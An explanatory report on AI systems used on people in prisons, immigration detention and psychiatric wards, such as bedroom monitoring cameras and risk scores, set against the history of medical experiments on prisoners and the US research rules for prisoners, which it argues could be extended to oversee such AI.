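# Safeguards for AI used on people in prison, detention and other custody

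## Who cannot opt out, and what AI is used on them

Prisons, jails, immigration detention centres, youth facilities, secure psychiatric hospitals and locked dementia units hold people in custody, meaning confinement they cannot choose to end. Many of these institutions now use artificial intelligence on the people they hold, for example to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend or to measure a sleeping psychiatric patient's pulse with a camera on the bedroom wall.

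People outside custody who distrust a piece of software can often switch to another doctor or phone company. Fully opting out means refusing an AI system and receiving an equivalent service or decision without it, at no penalty. Few people in custody can do that. How close they can come varies a good deal, and depends more on the rules of the institution running the system than on the technology.

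### Types of custody

States confine people for different reasons, and the reason affects what an institution may do to them. A convicted prisoner is serving a punishment that a court imposed, and in the United States keeps little privacy. *Technology Before, During, and After Incarceration* (Eiger, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) explains that protection against searches gives way to administrators' judgement in prison, although it remains unsettled whether prisoners keep a privacy interest in their digital lives.

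Pretrial jails hold people who have not been convicted, often because they cannot pay bail. In *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a jail may not punish these people but may restrict them to maintain security and good order, which is a broad exception. Eiger and colleagues think people awaiting trial can argue more credibly than convicted prisoners that blanket AI monitoring goes further than security requires, but county jails still use the monitoring tools.

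Immigration detention is civil custody. Its legal purpose is to make sure that a person attends a hearing or leaves the country, and the person need not have committed a crime. People in psychiatric detention are usually held because of illness and risk, though secure hospitals also take patients from the criminal courts and prisons. Residents of a locked dementia unit may not be accused of anything. They often lack capacity, the legal ability to make a particular decision, so a relative with legal authority decides for them, or staff and family decide what is in their "best interests". Youth facilities hold both young people awaiting a hearing and those who have had one, and a parent may have the power to consent for them.

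English guidance does not give detained psychiatric patients a firm right to refuse digital monitoring, even though civil custody is not a punishment. *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*, from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and care services in England, sets out what inspectors look for. Hospitals should be considering the views of patients detained under the Mental Health Act, and consent or a best-interests assessment for anyone else. Under NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, which date from February 2025 and also cover secure services, staff should always seek consent from a patient who has capacity. This gives a detained patient with capacity something closer to a veto than the CQC document does. Neither document necessarily settles what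 happens on a given ward. NSUN, a network of mental health service users, objected that the NHS principles urge hospitals to comply but don't require it.

### Four degrees of being unable to opt out

A single product shows most of the range. Oxevision is a camera system for bedrooms and isolation rooms on psychiatric wards, made by a company called LIO (formerly Oxehealth). An infrared camera films the room around the clock, and software estimates the patient's pulse and breathing rate from the video. As Wilkinson (2026), in *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*, describes it, the system can also alert a staff computer when a patient leaves the room or spends a long time in the toilet, and staff who take a reading can see a 15-second image. Around 40% of NHS trusts' mental health inpatient services use it, according to Williamson (2026), in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance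 Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*. (A trust is the public body that runs a group of hospitals.)

On the ordinary wards of one trust, Oxford Health, patients may refuse the camera and have staff check on them in person instead. The Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026), a paper from the public inquiry into the deaths of mental health patients in Essex, reports that the camera stays off until the patient agrees to it. Staff must check on every inpatient at least once an hour, day and night, and can do so by walking to the room, according to Oxford Health's patient leaflet, *Oxevision camera-sensors and the care in your room*. This comes close to a full opt-out, but clinicians may override a patient who lacks capacity if they judge the camera to be in that patient's best interests. The check in person may also wake the patient, which was one of the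 trust's reasons for trying cameras.

Eiger and colleagues found that most of the companies that supply American prisoners with calls and messages also advertise software for analysing them. Where a prison has bought both the service and the software, prisoners can formally refuse to have their phone calls analysed, but only by not calling home.

In other places a person is not allowed to refuse. East London NHS Foundation Trust uses Oxevision only in seclusion rooms, where staff isolate patients who are acutely disturbed. According to the Lampard Inquiry paper, the trust has no standard process for seeking consent. If a patient objects, staff record the objection, discuss it as a team and give the patient information about the system, but the patient cannot opt out unless the clinicians agree. The trust's reason is that people in seclusion are often too unwell and distressed to discuss consent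 meaningfully, and that waiting until they can could delay a safety check. The neighbouring North East London trust leaves the camera on by default in seclusion rooms. In July 2025 an internal review recommended that the trust stop using Oxevision in bedrooms and phase it out in seclusion. The trust removed it from most wards, but a January 2026 paper recommended keeping it in seclusion, with tighter governance.

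Finally, some people are not told about the AI used on them. A patient known as Miss B entered a psychiatric ward of Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust in 2021. By her account, as Wilkinson relates, there was no information on the ward about the Oxevision camera, and she got contradictory answers about whether it was recording her. She asked staff to switch it off, and they refused. In the spring of 2026 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which rules on complaints about the NHS, partly upheld her complaint. Williamson reports that it found the trust had not sought her consent, informed her adequately or turned the camera off when she asked, and that it told the trust to pay her £925. Her case was not isolated, since the trust admitted to the Lampard Inquiry that staff had relied on patients' "implicit consent", according to Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions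 on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech*.

After the ruling, the Essex trust considered pausing Oxevision but decided instead to keep the camera off unless a patient gives informed consent. *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Oxevision, describes the board minutes that record the change. On paper, patients in Essex went from not being told to having a right to refuse, while the same cameras stayed in place. Institutions that describe a monitoring system as all or nothing should have to explain why Essex could make this one optional for each patient.

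### A catalogue of prison technology

In a study of American prisons and jails, Eiger and colleagues catalogued 122 products from 53 companies. They presented the catalogue in June 2026 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. One of the researchers registered as a student for the September 2025 congress of the American Correctional Association, the country's largest annual trade show for prison technology, and collected brochures from every booth that sold technology. The team then searched online for the companies' other products. They sorted the products into 11 categories by what they do, who operates them and whom they target. Eight categories concern a person's time in prison or jail. The other three are policing tools, sentencing algorithms, and electronic monitoring of people released by a court or agency.

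This method finds what companies advertise, not what prisons use. It does not count the institutions that use a product or the people subject to it. Not all 122 products contain AI, since one category is prison hardware and network infrastructure. Some well-known suppliers are missing because they had no booth, including Palantir (data analysis), Clearview AI (facial recognition), Flock (licence plate cameras) and BI SmartLink (electronic monitoring). The researchers argue that these absences change little because each missing company would fit an existing category, which seems right for those four. The argument does not extend to health care, because the team excluded health-care booths as out of scope, so any medical AI that prisons buy is missing. A corrections trade show is also the wrong place to look for what psychiatric hospitals and dementia units use.

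The table groups the systems by function. The rows on prisons and jails follow Eiger and colleagues, and the row on health care describes English psychiatric wards.

| Function | Examples | Who buys | Who operates | Who is subject to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody decisions | Risk scores, intake interviews | Public agencies | Judges, prison staff | People accused of a crime, prisoners |
| Surveillance | Cameras, contraband scanners, call analysis | Prison and police agencies | Prison staff, police | Prisoners, visitors, the people prisoners talk to |
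| Health care | Bedroom cameras that measure pulse and breathing | NHS trusts | Ward staff | Patients, detained or not |
| Services | Messaging, media, education | Prison agencies | Prisoners, on a vendor's system | Prisoners and the people they write to |

In every row, the buyer is someone other than the person the system is used on. A vendor (a private supplier to a custodial institution) therefore does not directly lose sales when it annoys prisoners or patients.

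### What the systems do

Many custody decisions draw on a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as reoffend or commit violence. The tool behind the score compares the person with past cases. Suppose that in the old records, police rearrested 30 out of every 100 people with a certain age, criminal history and employment record within two years. The next person with that profile then gets a score of 30%, or a label such as "medium risk". The score cannot show whether this person belongs with the 30 or with the 70. If a prison decides to treat everyone at 30% as dangerous, 70 of every 100 people it flags will be false positives, people who would not have done what the tool predicted. (The numbers are invented, and real tools weigh many more facts, but the logic is the same.)

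COMPAS is the best known of these tools in the United States. The catalogue adds two from the company Vant4ge: STRONG-R for adults and M-PACT for young people, which rates a youth in 12 areas of life, including family, school, friendships and use of free time. CJTEC's *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Corrections*, a technology brief from around 2020 for American prison officials, lists uses for such scores in pretrial detention, sentencing, the choice of prison programmes, parole, and the level of supervision afterwards. Newer products, such as Aida, a chatbot that interviews people on arrival, also gather the information they score. Refusing to answer questions would not necessarily prevent a score, since a criminal record is already on file. Eiger and colleagues also object that sentencing algorithms ignore whether a lawyer or a social programme would lower the risk they estimate.

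Prisons use surveillance products mostly to make up for a shortage of staff. They record far more video and calls than officers can review, so software picks out the items that seem worth an officer's attention. The CJTEC brief quotes a researcher as saying that most prisoners' calls are innocuous. That is why officials want a filter, but it also means that the filter mostly processes conversations of no interest to security, including the speech of the people prisoners call, who have not been convicted of anything.

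Outside custody, people awaiting trial or an immigration hearing may wear an ankle tag or carry a tracking app, and many programmes charge them fees for it. One vendor, Securus, runs a round-the-clock monitoring centre in Houston, so company employees as well as officials can see the data. Someone who accepts a tag to get out of detention has chosen under pressure, even though a person tagged at home is not in custody. Most of what Eiger and colleagues report about immigration concerns this kind of tracking rather than systems inside detention centres. In *AI Use in the Criminal Justice and Immigration Systems Requires Strong Safeguards*, written for the Vera Institute of Justice, an American research and reform group, Bryant (2026) asks agencies in both systems always to disclose the AI they use.

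In health care, the claimed benefit of AI goes most directly to the person in custody, but that benefit is hard to establish, as the bedroom camera shows. LIO told Williamson that on the Essex wards alone its system had flagged 935 incidents involving ligatures and 436 of self-harm. These figures are counts of alerts. Without data from similar wards that lack the camera, nobody can tell how many of the incidents staff would have caught anyway. A systematic review for NHS England concluded that current evidence "does not support" using surveillance technologies on psychiatric wards to improve safety or care quality, or to cut costs. Alerts also help only if staff respond to them. Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* reports that a lawyer for the family of Elise Sebastian, who died on an Essex ward, says staff muted the alerts and left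 her alone for nearly 30 minutes.

The same cameras are used on older patients. LIO's head of patient safety told the inquiry the system had helped to prevent serious incidents, including falls on a dementia ward. In early 2024 a trust in Staffordshire began a pilot on an older people's ward and a small psychiatric intensive care unit. After six months staff praised it, particularly for physical health monitoring and patients' sleep, according to North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare Trust's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient care* (2025). Favourable staff feedback is some evidence, but weaker than a measured drop in falls would be. In October 2026 the Lampard Inquiry was still considering whether to call for a halt to Oxevision before its final report. Its chair had said she would make early recommendations if she found an urgent risk to patient safety,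 according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026).

The remaining category covers the messages, films and courses that prisoners use themselves. It is the only category in the catalogue whose intended user is the prisoner, and it most resembles ordinary consumer technology. However, the prison chooses the company, so a prisoner who dislikes its terms can go without the service but cannot switch to a competitor.

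Outside custody, people can refuse bad products, which gives sellers a reason to improve them. If people in custody mostly cannot refuse, they need some other protection. Some would borrow the rules that protect prisoners in medical research, others would put conditions on what governments buy, and others would ban certain uses altogether. Those who put security first doubt that a prisoner's consent should decide whether AI is used on them, and those concerned about untreated illness in prisons worry that heavy safeguards will keep out tools that patients need.

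## Medical experiments and abusive treatment in custody

From the 1940s to the early 1970s, researchers in American prisons infected prisoners with malaria, X-rayed their testicles and tested chemicals on their skin. Many of the men signed consent forms. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007), press exposés in the late 1960s and early 1970s helped turn opinion against the practice. A National Commission's 1976 report then led to Subpart C, the part of the federal research rules that adds protections for prisoners.

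Those rules cover only research, which the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Research Involving Prisoners* (1976) defines as activities "designed to develop generalizable new knowledge". A prison doctor who operates on someone is normally trying to treat that person, so the rules do not apply. They would also not normally apply to a prison that installs AI for everyday use. Abuses in ordinary care are therefore the closer precedent for most AI in custody, although the experiments left more evidence about how prisoners came to agree to take part.

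### Malaria at Stateville

In the mid-1940s, University of Chicago doctors infected 432 prisoners at Stateville Penitentiary in Illinois with malaria to test drugs for the US military. *Making Willing Bodies* (Harcourt, 2011) dates the start of the project to March 1944 and the first infections to 8 March 1945. The doctors held caged mosquitoes against each man's skin until ten infected ones had bitten him. Nathan Leopold, a prisoner who worked on the project as a laboratory technician and volunteered as a subject, recalled that men in the control group got no antimalarial drug until they had run a fever of at least 102°F (39°C) for five days in a row. He wrote that nearly everyone reached 106°F before treatment.

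Getting consent took little time. A doctor described the plan to eight or ten men, asked for questions and handed out a form releasing the university and the state from responsibility, which the men signed in front of a guard. They do seem to have heard about the main danger, since Leopold insisted that the doctors told every volunteer he might fall ill and might die, but prisoners in some later experiments were told less.

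The project paid each man between $10 and $100. Newspapers presented the volunteers as patriots who expected nothing in return, but in February 1947 the governor of Illinois promised special consideration for parole or clemency to the 445 men who had taken part during the war. His successor paroled 317 of them or shortened their sentences, according to a historian whom Harcourt cites. Early release was worth far more than the fee, and anyone who volunteered after 1947 had reason to hope for it. Conditions in the rest of the prison also made the offer more attractive. Ernest Beutler, one of the doctors, thought the men probably found the hospital unit more pleasant than the rock pile or the laundry.

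The *Chicago Daily Tribune* reported that no volunteer died, but Leopold's memoir describes one death connected with the drug tests. Nobody studied the survivors' long-term health.

The first subjects were all white, because the doctors wanted to exclude anyone who might have some immunity. In 1950 the researchers began using Black prisoners to find out why antimalarial drugs such as primaquine made some people dangerously ill. The University of Utah's *A new look at the Stateville prison malaria experiments* summarises what two ethicists, Hannah Allen and James Tabery, learned about this work. The Stateville researchers gave the men excessive doses of primaquine, and in up to 10% of the Black subjects the drug destroyed red blood cells faster than the body could replace them. Some men's kidneys or spleens began to fail. In 1956 the team traced the reaction to an inherited enzyme deficiency,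 which helped establish the practice of testing patients' genes before prescribing certain drugs.

The Black prisoners were paid less than the white prisoners. The researchers also published details that could identify them and recruited their family members. Tabery told the journal *Science* that this raises questions about how coercion can extend outside prison walls, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Somber details* (2025).

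Nazi doctors on trial at Nuremberg cited the Stateville malaria experiments in their defence, and the prosecution's expert answered that the Illinois prisoners had consented. *The Stateville penitentiary malaria experiments* explains that commentators long regarded the project as a model of ethical research but later treated it as a standard example of abuse. The consent forms were the same throughout, but readers had come to put less trust in a signature given in prison. The research stopped in 1974 amid national concern about consent and coercion.

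### Skin tests at Holmesburg

Commercial funding was important to the tests that Albert Kligman, a dermatologist at the University of Pennsylvania, ran from 1951 to 1974 at Holmesburg, a city prison in Philadelphia. WHYY's *50 years after Philadelphia halted prison medical testing, families seek reparations* reports that thousands of people were exposed. The tests covered household goods such as hair dye and detergent, as well as chemical warfare agents.

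In 1965 and 1966 Dow Chemical paid Kligman $10,000 to study dioxin, a poisonous contaminant of the herbicide Agent Orange, on about 75 men. He exposed prisoners to 468 times the dose in Dow's protocol. The records no longer exist, and the Environmental Protection Agency could not establish exactly who had taken part when it investigated in 1981. Kligman also tested the solvent DMSO. *Cell freezing and the biology of inexorability* describes a 24-week study in which 20 prisoners had the solvent applied to their skin daily from chin to pelvis. The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), penalised the DMSO work, but testing at the prison continued for years.

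Prisoners took part in the Holmesburg Prison experiments for money. Survivors and medical ethicists say the prisoners never gave true informed consent, according to WHYY's *College of Physicians issues ‘long overdue’ apology to Holmesburg Prison experiment survivors*.

The tests were no secret inside the prison. When Allen Hornblum first entered Holmesburg in 1971, as a 23-year-old literacy teacher, he saw so many men in bandages that he assumed the place was extremely violent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). His book about the tests, *Acres of Skin*, came out in 1998, 24 years after they ended. About 300 former subjects sued Kligman, the university, the city, Dow and Johnson & Johnson in 2000. A year later a court ruled that they had missed the legal deadline, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A brief history of the Holmesburg Prison experiments* (2024). Kligman died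 in 2010, still convinced he had done nothing wrong. The College of Physicians of Philadelphia, which had given him a lifetime achievement award in 2003, apologised in 2023.

### Radiation in Oregon and Washington

In April 1962 an accident at Hanford, a federal plutonium plant in Washington State, exposed workers to radiation. The workers wanted to know whether the exposure would make them sterile, but C. Alvin Paulsen, a fertility specialist at the University of Washington, could not tell them. The plant's managers encouraged him to apply for a federal grant and find out by experimenting on prisoners. Paulsen told High Country News that follow-up would be easy because prisoners "were a population that wasn't going anywhere". His former professor, Carl Heller, won a similar grant for work in Oregon.

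The two teams X-rayed the testicles of 64 prisoners in Washington and 67 in Oregon, starting in 1963. Congressional staff described the experiments in the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power's *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986). The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the federal nuclear programme, provided $1.08 million for the Oregon study and sought $505,000 for the Washington study. Single doses reached 400 roentgen in Washington and 600 in Oregon. Staff put the current limit for workers' reproductive organs at 5 roentgen a year. The men had to agree to a vasectomy afterwards, which the Oregon researchers thought necessary to avoid "contaminating the general population with irradiation induced mutants". Several men in Washington never had the operation, some because they changed their minds.

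Oregon prisoners received $5 to $10 for each treatment and $100 when they had the vasectomy. In Washington a prison job paid 25 cents a day, according to Seattle Weekly's *Balls at the Walls* (2006), so the $25 a man could earn from the experiment equalled 100 days' wages. In 1976 the federal agency then responsible suggested that the men may have volunteered mainly to contribute to medicine. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, an official inquiry in the 1990s, rejected this in its *ACHRE Report*, concluding that there was little doubt that most of the men volunteered for the money.

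Official accounts also differ on what the men were told about cancer. The congressional staff wrote that Oregon's consent procedure covered the possibility of testicular cancer. The advisory committee found that some men in both states received no warning about cancer, an inadequate one, or one only after they had enrolled. Both accounts could be true if the procedure included a warning that researchers did not always give properly. A former Washington prisoner told Seattle Weekly that the tests had sounded like "glorified chest X-rays". Three others told reporters, in coverage collected with the Associated Press' *Inmates Exposed to Radiation In Study on Reproduction*, that they took part for the money and would have refused had they known the dangers.

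The missing warnings were a failure even by the standards of the time. At a 1962 conference, researchers, prison officials and prison doctors agreed that an explanation to prisoners should leave out no risk. The advisory committee cited the conference as evidence of those standards, and concluded that the Oregon and Washington researchers also failed to meet the Atomic Energy Commission's own requirements.

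A review committee at the University of Washington stopped the tests there. No such committee had existed when Paulsen began in 1963. In 1969 he asked for permission to use neutron radiation, and the committee refused because it thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Its members had also debated whether prisoners could really volunteer. The Oregon programme lasted until 1973, when Heller had a disabling stroke and the state was reconsidering experiments in its prisons.

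Federal officials planned to monitor the men's health but dropped the plan in 1976 at the request of the US Attorney in Portland, after several of the men had sued. Oregon's legislature later ordered annual check-ups, which the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) helped to design. The CDC's *Draft Protocol for the Medical Followup of Oregon Prisoners* (1990) reports that staff could name all the radiation subjects and find the original dose records for most of them. Heller had also tested hormones and other drugs on prisoners, but the records of that work were too incomplete to show who had taken what.

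Washington settled a class action for $2.4 million in March 2000 (Sherrer, 2000, *Washington Radiation Suit Settled for $2.4 Million*). Oregon settled for about $1.5 million in April 2001 (Prison Legal News, *Oregon Radiation Suit Settled for $1.5 Million*).

### Harm in ordinary care

The research rules did not cover the sterilisation of women in California's prisons. Between the fiscal years 2005–06 and 2012–13, surgeons tied the fallopian tubes of 144 women prisoners to sterilise them. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit news organisation, revealed the practice in July 2013. Some former prisoners told its reporters that medical staff had pressed them to agree. By the centre's count, the state had paid doctors only about $147,000 for such operations between 1997 and 2010.

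The California State Auditor reviewed the 144 cases in June 2014 and found faults in the consent process for 39 of them. In 27 cases the doctor had not signed the statement that the woman appeared mentally competent and understood the operation's lasting effects. In 18 cases, some of them among those 27, there were possible violations of the required waiting period between consent and surgery. Almost none of the operations had the approvals that the prison medical system required. The auditor said the number of unlawful operations might be higher, because some hospital records no longer existed. A missing signature does not prove that a particular woman was unwilling, but the signature and the waiting period were meant to guard against pressure, which is hard to establish years later. California banned sterilisation for birth control in its prisons and jails in 2014, and in 2021 it set up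 a compensation fund that covers women sterilised in prison.

The Irwin County Detention Center in Georgia, run by the private company LaSalle Corrections, held people for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency responsible for immigration detention. Women there who needed a gynaecologist went to a local doctor, Mahendra Amin. The warning came from a nurse at the centre, Dawn Wooten, and advocacy groups drew on her account in a complaint they filed in September 2020.

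In November 2022, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that women at Irwin appeared to have undergone excessive, invasive and often unnecessary gynaecological procedures. The centre held roughly 4% of the women in ICE detention between 2017 and 2020, yet Amin carried out more than 90% of some procedures performed on ICE detainees nationwide, including laparoscopies, a form of keyhole surgery. Women told investigators that they had felt confused, afraid or violated, and some said they did not know what he had done to them. ICE had failed to notice that the federal government and Georgia had once sued Amin over billing, a case that he and other defendants settled without admitting liability.

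The subcommittee did not substantiate the most widely reported allegation, that Amin had performed hysterectomies on many women, and Amin denied wrongdoing. The figures on other procedures are still strong evidence. ICE paid for the treatment, so it could have compared one doctor's work with the national pattern well before the nurse came forward. ICE stopped holding people at Irwin in 2021.

Robert Karas, the doctor contracted by Washington County, Arkansas, to run medical care at its jail, gave prisoners ivermectin, a drug against parasites, for Covid-19. The FDA had not approved the drug for that use and had warned against it. The practice became public in August 2021, when a county official raised it at a meeting. Prisoners who sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union said staff had told them the pills were vitamins, antibiotics or steroids. The state medical board took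 no action against Karas. The lawsuit ended in 2023 with a settlement that paid each plaintiff $2,000 and required better consent procedures.

Karas defended the prescriptions as treatment. If he had set up a study of whether ivermectin worked, a review committee might have had to approve it first and ask what prisoners would be told. An institution that tries an unproven AI system on the people it holds could avoid the same scrutiny by calling the trial ordinary use.

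### Deaths in immigration detention since 2025

Poor care in custody can also raise the death rate. *Dying in Detention*, a Human Rights Watch report (Williams, 2026), found that 52 people died in ICE custody between 20 January 2025 and 4 June 2026. The number of people in detention also rose, to a record of more than 71,000 in January 2026, but deaths rose much faster. The annual mortality rate was about 140% higher in the year from January 2025 than in the year before. It was nearly four times the rate under the Biden administration and more than two and a half times the rate under the first Trump administration. It had also passed its level during the Covid-19 pandemic.

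These comparisons account for the growth in detention, but they do not show what caused the deaths. A change in the age or health of the people ICE detains could also raise the rate. In absolute terms, if ICE had held 71,000 people, the January figure, on each of the 500 days, 52 deaths would be about 53 a year per 100,000 people in detention. The real rate is higher if the average number in detention was below 71,000.

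Human Rights Watch asked medical experts from Physicians for Human Rights to review the 39 deaths in the first 12 months, assessing what had happened to each person before death and whether the care described in the documents was adequate. The organisation also interviewed relatives, lawyers and former cellmates. The experts had supplementary medical records in only two cases and otherwise relied on the available documents. Williams concludes that the deaths indicate violations of ICE policy and international human rights law, and criticises a lack of openness about them. The evidence for a sharp rise in mortality is stronger than the evidence about how many of the 52 people would have lived with better care.

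### Recurring conditions and what AI could share

Five conditions recur in the named cases, though no case has to show all of them for people to suffer harm.

| Condition | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Payment or favours in return for taking part | Stateville, Holmesburg, Oregon and Washington |
| False or missing information | Holmesburg, Oregon and Washington, Irwin, Arkansas |
| Outside researchers or contractors with little supervision | Holmesburg, Irwin, Arkansas |
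| Incomplete or lost records | Holmesburg, Heller's drug tests in Oregon, California |
| Exposure by journalists, staff or local officials, often late | Holmesburg, California, Irwin, Arkansas |

Researchers paid prisoners because they needed volunteers. Staff in the three ordinary-care cases did not need volunteers, and most AI in custody resembles those cases because an institution can switch a system on without offering prisoners anything. Inducement returns when a prisoner must accept monitoring to get something else, such as a phone call home, and harsh conditions increase the pressure to accept. *Stakeholder-engaged research is necessary across the criminal-legal spectrum* lists time away from the cell block, with medical staff who were less abusive than many guards, among the rewards that drew prisoners into research. Contact with family could be at least as hard to turn down.

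Of the problems in these cases, missing information applies most directly to AI. The Essex psychiatric patient who got contradictory answers about the camera in her bedroom was in a similar position to the Arkansas prisoners who did not know what their pills were. AI can also leave even honest staff unable to inform people. The radiation researchers knew about the cancer risk and could have told every man, but a nurse or prison officer who uses a company's software may not know how often it makes mistakes, and so cannot tell the person it affects.

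The same ignorance makes contractors harder to supervise. ICE could have compared Amin's work with that of other gynaecologists, but a prison checking an AI system needs data on how the system performs on the people held there, and it may have to get that data from the vendor it is checking.

AI could leave better records than the older cases did, because software can log every alert and score automatically. About two decades after the Oregon radiation experiments, detailed dose records helped the CDC to reconstruct what had happened to the subjects. Logs will help only if the institution keeps them, records which version of the software was running and lets outsiders inspect them.

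Harm from AI may be harder to discover, however. Hornblum could see the bandages on prisoners at Holmesburg, but a prisoner moved to a stricter wing because of a faulty risk score may never learn that software played a part in the decision.

AI in custody also differs from these experiments in its purpose. Paulsen wanted to find the dose that would make men sterile, so injury was part of the design. A hospital that installs a camera to measure pulse rates does not intend to hurt anyone. Staff can also switch the camera off, while a surgeon cannot reliably reverse a sterilisation. But a patient can die if staff trust a system that misses an emergency, and software can repeat the same error on a much larger scale. The radiation experiments involved 131 men in two prisons, whereas a state may apply a faulty risk score to every prisoner it holds.

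## The case for applying research rules for prisoners to AI

A university that uses a federal health grant to test a suicide-screening program on prisoners must first get approval from a committee that includes a prisoner or someone qualified to speak for prisoners. A prison that buys the same program and uses it on everyone usually needs no such approval, even though the prisoners face much the same risks. The case for extending research rules to AI starts from this difference in oversight.

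Experiments on people need review because nobody knows how they will turn out, the subjects bear the risk, and other people get much of the benefit. The same is true when a prison first uses an unproven AI system. Nobody knows how often the system will be wrong about the people in that prison, and they live with its mistakes while the vendor and the prison find out whether it works. Unlike volunteers in a study, prisoners cannot withdraw from classification, the process that assigns each of them a security level, so using an untested AI system for it arguably needs more review than a study with volunteers.

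People who work in corrections sometimes call these trials experiments. The National Institute of Corrections, a federal agency that advises prisons, has a web page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that lists an article urging pilot programmes and experiments to find out the technology's strengths, weaknesses and costs. Cartwright (2026) reports in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that Michigan planned to begin testing a new classification system in some men's prisons on 1 December 2026, before deciding whether to use it more widely.

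Prisons routinely make changes without asking a committee, even when the results are uncertain, as when a warden rewrites the visiting timetable. If every untested change counted as an experiment, a prison could barely function, so the argument for applying research rules to AI needs a limit. A reasonable limit would be to cover only systems whose accuracy on the people in custody is unknown and whose output affects something serious, such as housing, medical care or a release date. This would include a chatbot whose interviews feed into parole decisions but not a spam filter for staff email.

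The research rules for prisoners were written with drugs, diseases and behavioural studies in mind, so applying their reasoning to AI extends it beyond those subjects.

### What the National Commission found

Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects partly to find out whether prisoners who joined experiments had enough information and freedom to choose. Commission members and staff visited four prisons and two outside research facilities that used prisoners. The Commission interviewed prisoners who had taken part in research and prisoners who had not, held a public hearing, and convened a conference to hear the views of minorities.

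Some prisoners did not want to be protected from research. In November 1975, the leader of a group of prisoners at Jackson State Prison in Michigan told visitors that the research unit was the only place in the prison where people didn't die. "Just what is it that you think you are protecting us from?" the leader asked. The Institute of Medicine reprints the speech.

The commission agreed that living conditions and health care were seriously deficient across American prisons, but it took this as a reason to restrict research. It reasoned that deprivation allowed researchers to bring prisoners "types of research that persons better situated would ordinarily refuse". Officials or powerful prisoners could also manipulate who got a place in a study, and the social classes that most prisoners came from seldom got the full benefit of medical progress. The commission decided that respect for prisoners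 consisted in "protection from exploitation".

This part of its reasoning applies quite well to AI, better than the concern about payments does. Prisoners are not the buyers, so a vendor can sell prisons a product that free people would turn down.

The commission made five recommendations. It would have allowed low-risk studies of prisons and prisoners, and research on treatments likely to help the individual prisoner. For any other research, it wanted a national ethics body to confirm that the study met an important need, that involving prisoners was fair, and that their participation was highly voluntary. It also wanted proof that researchers were competent and their facilities adequate, and it wanted a committee to review every study. It would have let existing research continue for at least a year.

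The conditions for that riskier research included standards for the prison, such as adequate living space, single cells, working toilets, clean showers and a properly staffed, externally accredited medical service. The government left these standards out of the regulations. They would have directly addressed the Jackson prisoners' complaint, since a man who already has a decent cell and a doctor would not be choosing the research unit to get them. By the same logic, a prison with almost no mental health staff would have to hire some before it tested a therapy chatbot, because otherwise its prisoners would be choosing between the chatbot and no care.

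### How Subpart C works

The federal health department, now called HHS, issued Subpart C in November 1978. It covers biomedical and behavioural research involving prisoners that the department conducts or supports.

Under the research rules, a "prisoner" is anyone involuntarily confined in a penal institution, including people awaiting trial. The term also covers people held elsewhere under a law that provides an alternative to prosecution or prison, such as a defendant whom a court sends to a secure hospital. It does not cover residents of a locked dementia unit or, apparently, psychiatric patients committed purely because of illness. Immigration detention is hard to classify because it is civil and no court has sentenced the detainee. Applying the rules to AI in all forms of custody would therefore require a wider definition.

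"Minimal risk" means the risk of physical or psychological harm that healthy people normally face in daily life or in routine medical, dental or psychological examinations. An advisory subcommittee that reviewed Subpart C for HHS took this to mean a healthy person in a safe environment outside prison, so a researcher cannot justify a little more danger by arguing that prison is already violent. A version for AI would also have to count lost liberty as harm. If a faulty AI summary leads a parole board to keep someone in prison for another year, the main harm is the loss of liberty, which is not obviously physical or psychological.

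An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research before it starts, must meet two extra conditions when a study involves prisoners. Most of its members, not counting any prisoners, must have no connection with the prison apart from serving on the board. At least one member must be a prisoner or a prisoner representative with the background to speak for prisoners' interests. Boards have had trouble finding suitable people, and the advisory subcommittee suggested looking among former prisoners and prisoners' relatives.

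Some AI suppliers already seek prisoners' views. Recidiviz, the non-profit behind Michigan's system, says in *Case Planning* that it developed a planning assistant for corrections staff in consultation with current and former prisoners, among others. Consultation probably improves the product, but a supplier can ignore the people it consults, whereas under the research rules a prisoner representative helps decide whether a study goes ahead.

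The board may approve a study only if it makes seven findings:

1. The research belongs to a permitted category.
2. Any advantages of taking part, compared with ordinary prison life, are not so large that they impair the prisoner's ability to weigh the risks.
3. The risks are ones that volunteers outside prison would accept.
4. Selection is fair, and neither prison authorities nor other prisoners can interfere with it arbitrarily. Researchers must normally choose any control group at random.
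5. Prisoners receive the information in language they can understand.
6. Parole boards will not take participation into account, and each prisoner knows this in advance.
7. If prisoners may need examination or care afterwards, the study provides for it, allowing for the different lengths of their sentences.

The rules permit four categories of research on prisoners. The first two are studies of the causes and effects of imprisonment and criminal behaviour, and studies of prisons as institutions or of prisoners as incarcerated people. Both allow only minimal risk and inconvenience. The third covers conditions that particularly affect prisoners as a class, such as hepatitis or drug addiction, and the health secretary must consult experts and publish a notice before such a study can start. The fourth covers practices that are intended, and reasonably likely, to improve the subjects' own health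 or well-being. The secretary must also consult experts about these studies if some prisoners will be in a control group that may not benefit.

In June 2003 HHS added a waiver for epidemiology, in effect a narrow fifth category. Researchers may include prisoners when they count all cases of a disease, or when they study its risk factors in a population that also includes non-prisoners. The study must involve no more than minimal risk and inconvenience, and the board must still review it.

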